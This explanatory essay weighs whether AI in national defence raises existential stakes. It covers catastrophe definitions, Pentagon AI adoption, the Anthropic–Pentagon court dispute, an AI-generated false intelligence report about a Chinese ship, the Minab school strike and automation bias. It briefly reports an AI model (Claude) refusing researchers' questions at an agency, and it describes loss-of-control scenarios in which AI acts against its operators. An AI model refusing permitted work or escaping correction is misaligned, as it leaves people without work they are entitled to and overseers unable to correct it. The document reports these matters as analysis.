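# Does AI in national defence raise existential stakes? The arguments and where they overreach

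## What does it mean to call AI in defence an existential matter?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and their suppliers use for work that once needed human judgement, such as reading intelligence, choosing targets, steering vehicles and planning supplies. Governments, AI companies and their critics often discuss it in the language of survival. Some warn that a country without it may fall to a rival, others that the technology could help bring humanity to an end. Existential-stakes framing presents a decision about military AI as one on which the survival of humanity or of a country depends. Advocates of faster adoption use it as readily as advocates of restraint. (Political scientists speak of securitisation when people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.)

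*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) opens with a typical use of the term, affirming "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. He was in dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, over two uses his company would not permit: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

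That sentence could mean three things. A democracy that neglects AI might be unable to stop an invader and so lose its independence. Autocracies with better AI might permanently impose their rule on the whole world. Or weak defences might invite a war that kills a large part of the world's population. Amodei did not specify which he meant, and evidence for one reading does little to support the others.

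It is easier to tell what other speakers mean. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, had American power in mind when he called AI a race that the United States cannot lose. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian newspaper article, reports his remark and cites Politico.

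### Three claims and the cases that separate them

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave it roughly this form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Greaves (2023) argued in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow, because some futures with survivors seem about as bad. Her examples include a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe. The US Congress chose the narrower definition in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title (2022), where "existential risk" means only the potential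 for human extinction. An American official and a philosopher can therefore both use the term correctly and still disagree about what it covers.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of the world's people, but humanity could recover from it. Specialists often set the bar lower. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm, and treats existential risk as a subset. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions within a few years. They needed an explicit number because wars involving military AI might kill hundreds of thousands or a few million people, which is close to the threshold. One million is about one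 person in eight thousand, so a weapon could cause a "global catastrophe" in their sense without coming close to threatening civilisation.

The national-survival claim is that a particular state would lose its independence or be destroyed. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect (one person, a region or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover or the harm is terminal. Genocide is terminal but local, whereas an existential catastrophe is both terminal and global. The loss of a state is local, and whether it is terminal depends on what happens to its people and whether they can regain self-government.

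A war that killed a billion people, about one in eight of those alive, and left the rest able to rebuild would be the worst event in recorded history and a global catastrophe, but not an existential one. Bostrom thought that civilisation would probably be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would fail. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only the second would prevent all later generations from existing.

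The reverse case is a state that surrenders and is absorbed by a neighbour with almost no fighting. The national-survival claim comes true, but the world's population and long-term prospects may be much as before. Preventing such a loss can still justify heavy defence spending, since people have always fought for independence without believing that the species depended on it.

A permanent worldwide tyranny is harder to classify. It could arrive with few deaths, so it would not meet a definition based on the death toll, and it would also fall outside the American legal definition of existential risk. Under the philosophers' definition it is a central example, and every state but the ruling one would also have lost its independence. But permanence is hard to establish. As Greaves points out, somebody writing shortly after such a takeover could not know for certain that it would last. If the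 regime collapsed after sixty years, it would have done terrible harm, but humanity would recover. Anyone who warns of existential catastrophe by this path must therefore show not only that AI would help a dictator but also why the regime would not collapse.

Whether a threat is to one country or to humanity's whole future matters because, on one argument, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth a great many lives. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives about a century, there will be some 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or a hundred million, lives. The same reduction in the risk that a country of a hundred million people is annihilated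 is worth one life, counting only its present inhabitants. A speaker who establishes a threat to one country and then reasons as if humanity's whole future were at stake has multiplied the importance of the matter by a hundred million without any new evidence. The calculation is also contested because it adds up the value of lives and gives people who do not yet exist the same weight as the living. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics reject this, though their adherents may still regard a permanent tyranny as an extremely serious disaster.

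### The layers of defence infrastructure

The phrase "AI in defence" is as loose as "existential". Defence infrastructure has six layers, which differ in how many people and decisions come between a machine's output and the use of force.

Office software drafts and summarises text and helps process contracts. In intelligence analysis, programs search images, intercepted messages and documents for the few items an analyst should see. Decision-support systems sort information or propose options while a person makes the decision, and some suggest targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of US Central Command using Claude in a military operation through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform.

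Autonomous weapons select and attack targets with varying degrees of human involvement. Amodei calls the weapons now used in Ukraine partially autonomous and uses "fully autonomous" only for those that remove people from the process entirely. The idea is older than modern AI. Maas and colleagues trace it to Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound. Dozens of navies have for years used guns that can fire by themselves as a last defence against missiles.

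Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. All of this depends on the industries that supply armed forces, from munitions plants and power companies to chip factories, data centres and AI developers. Many of these firms serve mostly civilian customers, and many of their facilities are outside the country that depends on them.

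Maas and colleagues judged in 2023 that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, given their cost and how many industry could build. They saw a much greater danger in the interaction of AI and nuclear weapons. An argument about AI in missile warning therefore has little bearing on software that schedules truck repairs, and that software's good safety record is no evidence that AI is safe in missile warning.

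Errors can still pass from one layer to another. In spring 2026, an intelligence report written with AI help wrongly flagged a Chinese vessel as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons, and US forces came close to boarding the ship, according to Department of War information in The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. No autonomous weapon was involved. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that, judging by public reports, the analyst had used a chatbot, not a purpose-built targeting tool. If he is right, a mistake from a general-purpose writing aid passed through intelligence analysis and nearly led to a naval operation.

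### Language models and their errors

A chatbot is built on a language model, an AI system that learns from text and can answer questions, write and, with tools, carry out tasks. Its developers start with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers and train it to predict the next word or word fragment throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Further training on good answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions turns this predictor into an assistant. When a user asks a question, the model computes the probability of each possible next fragment, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

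Those numbers hold a great deal of knowledge, because predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some chemistry. But the basic procedure has no step that checks a finished sentence against the world. Suppose an analyst asks what a certain ship loaded in March, and the model has no record of it. The model can still produce a typical answer, with a port, a tonnage and the name of a component. That answer may read like a genuine cargo manifest and be wrong throughout. Engineers call this a hallucination. Training can encourage it when a grader gives marks for correct answers and none for "I don't know", because this rewards guessing.

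Developers have made such errors much rarer by connecting models to search engines and databases, letting them run calculations, and training them to respond "I don't know" when they lack an answer. These remedies work best where a computer can verify the output, as with a program that either runs or fails. A claim about what is in a ship's hold can only be checked by opening the hold. As a tool becomes more reliable, people who seldom find mistakes in its output also tend to stop checking it enough before accepting it, which psychologists call automation bias.

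Much military AI is not based on language models. For example, software that recognises vehicles in aerial images typically fails by misidentifying an object unlike those it was trained on. Language models have added a general tool that people can use for almost any task, including tasks for which nobody tested it.

### High stakes and raised stakes

Nuclear weapons put hundreds of millions of lives at risk decades before anyone built a chatbot. Someone who says that the stakes in nuclear command and control are high is right, and has so far said nothing about AI. To say that AI raises the stakes is to compare two worlds, one with the technology and one without it. A simple expression keeps the comparison honest:

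risk = chance of the triggering event × chance that it grows to catastrophe × severity

AI may raise or lower any of the three terms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance of a false alarm serious enough to reach a head of state, and a 1% chance that such an alarm leads to nuclear war. The yearly chance of war by this path is 0.1%. Now suppose AI filters the sensor data well enough to halve the chance of a serious false alarm, but faster procedures leave leaders less time to think and triple the chance that an alarm leads to war. The yearly chance of war rises by half, to 5% × 3%, or 0.15%, even though the AI did what its makers promised. If the loss of thinking time had less than doubled the chance that an alarm leads to war, the same system would have reduced the risk.

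Some experts expect AI in defence to raise some risks of war and lower others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that automation will shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, but they allow that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and misjudgements that lead people into war. AI could also make war less severe. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2021 that it could spare civilians by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis that, according to The Western Journal, blamed mistaken identification for roughly half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan.

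The expression needs one more factor for an existential catastrophe, the chance that humanity never recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that it ends in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control. They add a separate term for reaching such an end without a catastrophe first, for instance because people gradually hand over decisions they can never take back. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, similarly divide the path to extinction into how a disaster starts, how it becomes global and how it reaches everyone. Prevention, response and resilience can each stop it, so a technology may be dangerous merely because it weakens one of these defences.

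People also mean different things by a "world without AI". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that in September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital officer, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". He has in mind a world in which America holds back and China does not. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate a pause, has in mind a world in which both hold back. AI could lower the risk to the United States in the first comparison and raise the risk to everyone in the second, so the two men can disagree about policy even if they agree on the facts. Part of the danger in the second comparison is structural risk, which arises because a technology changes incentives and relations between actors, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions.

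There are several main arguments that AI in defence raises existential stakes. The most familiar is that a false report or a hasty decision could start a war or make one worse. Another is that AI could weaken deterrence even when it works properly. If AI could find a state's submarines and mobile missiles, or if the state's leaders merely feared that it could, they might doubt their ability to retaliate and be tempted to fire first. A third is that if armies, power grids and banks rely on the same few models or data centres, a single fault could disable many of them together.

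Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people can no longer correct them, could lead to an existential catastrophe with or without a war. So could a small group's seizure of power with the help of obedient machines. Some people in the defence establishment worry about loss of control. In *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans ...*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

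The danger of having too little AI is losing a race to a rival, and it relates mainly to the claim that national survival is at stake. Rendall and colleagues accept that a rival might overtake the United States, but they oppose a race because trying to win it would make both war and loss of control over AI more likely.

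## How deeply is AI built into armed forces and their suppliers?

Armed forces used AI long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, US planners used a program called DART to help move troops and supplies, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group. The paper cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Even the 2028 figure is less than 2% of the roughly $2.4 trillion that the world spent on its armed forces in 2023. But spending understates the reach of software, because one program can serve a whole army.

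How soldiers and officials use AI is a better measure of how deeply it is built in. Governments announce many AI systems, field fewer and, as far as outsiders can tell, have used fewer still in combat.

### The American plan

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told the armed forces to become "AI-first". That day the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy that set up seven projects, with first demonstrations due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are language models that carry out a series of steps by themselves using other software, and a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Others cover new tactics, simulation, deterrence and office work.

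Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. That would give testers at most a month to learn how a new model fails. He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed.

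Hegseth's reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He did not define the word and may also have meant agreement among offices. Either way, he based an instruction on the argument about losing a race without estimating either risk. The memorandum is good evidence of what the department wants, but no evidence that agents already run any part of a kill chain.

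### Office work and programming

The project with the most visible results is GenAI.mil, a secure platform on which military and civilian staff can use commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, and said that more than 1.7 million of its just over three million staff had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

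That figure includes everyone who has ever signed on. In *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Constantin (2026) describes the first six months of growth and calls the 1.5 million "daily" users. The department's figure is for unique users, so somebody who tried the platform once in January counts as much as somebody who works in it all day. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the platform supported more than 100,000 custom agents by July, which is a firmer sign of regular use.

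Most of this work is clerical. The department describes the new ChatGPT version as a tool for unclassified documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials have also boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This use involves no weapons, but a hallucinated figure could mislead lawmakers, who rely on such reports to supervise the armed forces.

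AI coding assistants are office tools, but the code they draft may later run in a radar or a missile. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules in force since 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models and versions they used. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a function on which safety or security depends. The rules suggest that the Pentagon expects AI-written code to be common in military software.

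### Intelligence, targeting and weapons

Project Maven is the best-known American use of AI in intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon started it in 2017, with Google as a partner, because American military drones and satellites collected more images than analysts could look at. The project used convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from labelled pictures to recognise patterns such as the outline of a vehicle. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took over. Its Maven Smart System is now central to NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme, according to the Belfer Center.

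Maven is a decision-support system, so an officer still chooses the target. The value of that human judgement depends on how much time the officer has. To use invented numbers, if a system proposes 60 targets an hour and two officers split the checking, they can spend two minutes on each target. If a better system proposes 300 an hour and the staff stays the same, they have 24 seconds for each. A person still approves every strike, but is much more likely to be swayed by automation bias.

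Several armed forces have used such systems in war. Ukraine combined commercial satellite images with secret intelligence in Palantir's MetaConstellation and used the results for long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. Israel has used Lavender and Gospel, which draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to identify targets. The Belfer Center credits these tools with speed and precision but warns that relying heavily on AI in decisions may lead to unintended engagements.

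Less is documented about American use. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the 2026 war with Iran, even after its talks with the company had broken down. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. "Support" can mean anything from translating intercepted messages to ranking targets. Kane and Chaudhry's account of Central Command using Claude through Maven makes it plausible that Claude had a role near targeting, but none of these reports establishes that a model chose whom to attack.

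The gap between announcements and evidence is widest for weapons that pick their own targets. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth headquarters directing US forces in the field, but the plan is little evidence of how autonomously its weapons will operate.

People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap. On some partially autonomous drones in Ukraine, the pilot picks a target and software steers the last stretch, where jamming may cut the radio link. An older kind of weapon circles over an area and dives at any radar that switches on. A person chooses the area and the type of target, but nobody approves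 the particular radar. Whether fully autonomous weapons are already in service depends on how one classifies this older kind.

### China, Russia and Europe

Most public information about China's military AI concerns plans and experiments. The government published a national AI plan in 2017, and in 2020 it made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies, an official part of modernising its armed forces by 2035. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate battle simulations. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, which should make it easier to move civilian advances into military use. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to check its plans against.

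Much less is reliably known about Russia. Vladimir Putin predicted in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, and this is often quoted as if it described a Russian capability. Russia flies enormous numbers of drones over Ukraine, but there is little dependable information on which of their decisions are automated.

European states rely partly on American products, including Maven. NATO adopted principles for responsible use of AI in 2021, and Britain published a defence AI strategy in 2022. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, exempts systems intended exclusively for military use. There is also no binding global agreement on military AI.

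### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Much of what outsiders know about language models in the US armed forces came out through a court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already running on classified systems. The company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it considered unsafe. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* sets out the Pentagon's position that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operations.

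Talks failed in February 2026. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, later pointed out that the proposal would have treated the company as essential to national security, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

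Press accounts differ on how long the ban on Anthropic lasted because there were two bans. On 3 March Hegseth excluded the company under a section of military procurement law and also under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the first exclusion in California and the second in Washington. In the California case, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. Someone who follows only that case will conclude that the ban lasted one month or six. The exclusion under the 2018 act remained in force after both rulings.

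Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the company had no hidden access to models running in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions. It read the 2018 act as requiring only a reasonable judgement that a product poses a risk, not bad intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The judges accepted that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to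 deaths. The dissenting judge thought that the act requires malice.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning applies to every large developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and update them regularly.

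The administration's public statements on the ban have not always been consistent. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, reaffirmed the ban in early September after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had suggested a different position. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the latest reported step, the government asked the court on 18 November to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

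For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. On 20 November Michael confirmed that the label stands and that the department does not use Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader list than the two uses the company refused, according to the court record.

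OpenAI, whose models the Pentagon has adopted, says its contracts contain similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 8 July, the day Hegseth's deadline for "any lawful use" clauses expired, OpenAI stated that its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If this is accurate, the department has accepted limits from one supplier much like those it would not accept from another. Outsiders cannot read the clauses that determine how firmly these limits bind.

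### New rules

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump changed the rules for every supplier. On 5 June he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which revoked President Biden's policy on AI in national security (National Security Memorandum 25) and its attached guidance. Agencies must now ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

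*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' assessments of the change. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes that Biden relied on voluntary testing of the most advanced models through a civilian standards body, whereas Trump moves testing into the security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents made commanders answerable for how their units use AI. But he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to apply the policy as written.

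Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The directive has never banned such weapons, and no US statute bans them either. The directive requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but what counts as appropriate is open to argument. Beyond the laws of war, the main American limit on autonomous weapons is therefore a policy that the Pentagon writes for itself, which helps explain why Anthropic wanted more than a promise of lawful use. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits.

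### A few suppliers

Nguyen describes the American security agencies as running on AI infrastructure they do not own. They are among the largest customers for a technology they did not design and cannot replicate. Edwards lists OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services as the companies whose products the Pentagon has at higher classification levels. Smaller states depend on foreign companies even more, because few can afford to train a leading model and export controls keep some from buying the best chips.

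The Anthropic dispute showed how quickly a large customer can change models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that, according to Michael, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September, about six months after the ban. That is quick for military procurement, but longer than many wars last. The government still did not want to do without the company altogether, and it kept discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is especially good at finding and repairing security flaws.

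Hegseth and Trump both want several competing suppliers, and the January strategy calls for systems built from parts that another company can replace. This reduces dependence on any one AI developer, but does much less to reduce dependence on the companies that supply chips and data centres. Rival models often run on NVIDIA's chips, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Its main factories are in Taiwan. A handful of companies own most of the large data centres. Dependence on chipmakers is also slower to reduce, because a chip factory takes years to build, while the Pentagon took months to move to another model.

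### Lethal decisions and official secrecy

There is ample public evidence that armed forces use AI for paperwork and analysis, and good evidence that it helps them find targets. There is much less evidence that any state lets a machine decide to kill a particular person without human approval. The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's limit shows that it wanted to keep that option open, but doesn't show that it has used it.

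The sparse record is weak evidence that nobody has delegated such decisions. Defence ministries publicise their office software but classify their targeting, so the public might see little more than it does now even if a fully autonomous system were in regular use. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for his June memorandum. The court cases revealed some of Claude's refusals, but not the tasks it performed in Iran.

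Outsiders do not know which model versions run in which military systems, what role AI plays in missile warning, or how often an analyst's chatbot has produced a mistake like the false report about the Chinese ship. They also do not know how long officers spend on each proposed target or how many they reject. An officer who approves a thousand proposals in a row may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. Outsiders would need a count of the errors found afterwards to know which, and armed forces seldom publish one.

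## Could an AI error or a rushed decision start a war between nuclear powers?

The argument that an AI error or a rushed decision could start a war between nuclear powers has four steps. First, an AI system produces a false assessment, or passes one on before anyone has confirmed it. Second, people with little time accept it. Third, their forces board a ship or fire a missile. Fourth, the other side, knowing only that somebody has attacked it, hits back, and the fighting grows until one government considers using nuclear weapons. This could happen without anyone wanting a large war. Strategists use the term "inadvertent escalation" for a conflict that grows more severe because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended.

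AI matters most in the first two steps. The later steps depend on what governments do once force is in use, and governments have decades of experience with false reports from people and older machines. Language models have recommended escalation in some simulated crises, but bad advice is a different problem from false information.

### The Chinese ship

The closest known case is the false report about a Chinese vessel in spring 2026. CNN made it public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN's questions.

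Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The United States was at war with Iran, partly over Iran's nuclear programme, so such a cargo must have seemed plausible and urgent. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation.

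The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first because it put the claim in the usual report format. This made it look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources, and officers are used to acting on such reports. An officer who sees the same claim as a chatbot's answer on a screen knows that a chatbot wrote it.

Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the ship's name, the date and the real cargo are still unknown. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The distinction may matter little, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

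Knowing why officials took a second look would be more useful. If a rule required them to check the evidence before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late. But if they checked only because one officer happened to have doubts, the next false report may get through. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks the report had passed before it reached the people planning the operation. Officials told CNN that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI output, so it is reasonable to suspect that the false report was caught by luck.

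The claim by one of CNN's sources that the report "almost started a war" goes further than the known facts. In 1993, a very similar false report that had nothing to do with AI led the United States to accuse the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks until China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, where inspectors found none of the chemicals. China was furious and Washington refused to apologise, but nobody fired a shot. The 2026 operation was more dangerous, because armed Americans would presumably have boarded without permission, in the middle of a war, and China's navy is now far stronger. Even so, a diplomatic crisis seems a more likely result than a battle.

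Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give their inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Gulf News reports that the senators also want to know whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting have stayed secret. They have some reason to ask, since one of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the ship in a letter to Trump in late October and requested a briefing by 11 November. No official findings about the ship have become public.

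### The strike on the Minab school

The senators' letter also cites an error that nobody caught. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

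The school building had once belonged to a military compound. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. So it still listed the school as a military facility, and officers at Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from the old entry without comparing it with recent images, according to Just Security.

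Trump had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Palantir's Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and none of their members reviewed the site.

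Early accounts cleared AI of blame. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Armed forces also hit the wrong targets without AI. In April, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compared the Minab school strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

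Later accounts of the Pentagon's investigation, which remains unpublished, complicate this. Officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements can be true. People made the false entry, and nothing published so far shows that a machine decided to strike the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses. But faster software left people fewer chances to notice the mistake, and misplaced trust in the software gave them less reason to look.

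Minab shows that a false record can pass through a modern targeting system and lead to a lethal strike. It is not evidence about how a nuclear power would respond, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already under attack.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias, the habit of checking a machine's output too little, takes two forms. People may overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it, as at Minab, or follow its wrong answer despite having evidence against it.

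In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

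Professionals make such mistakes too. Mosier and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias* (1998) that every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message in a simulator shut the engine down. The other indications were normal, and the pilots had earlier said that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown.

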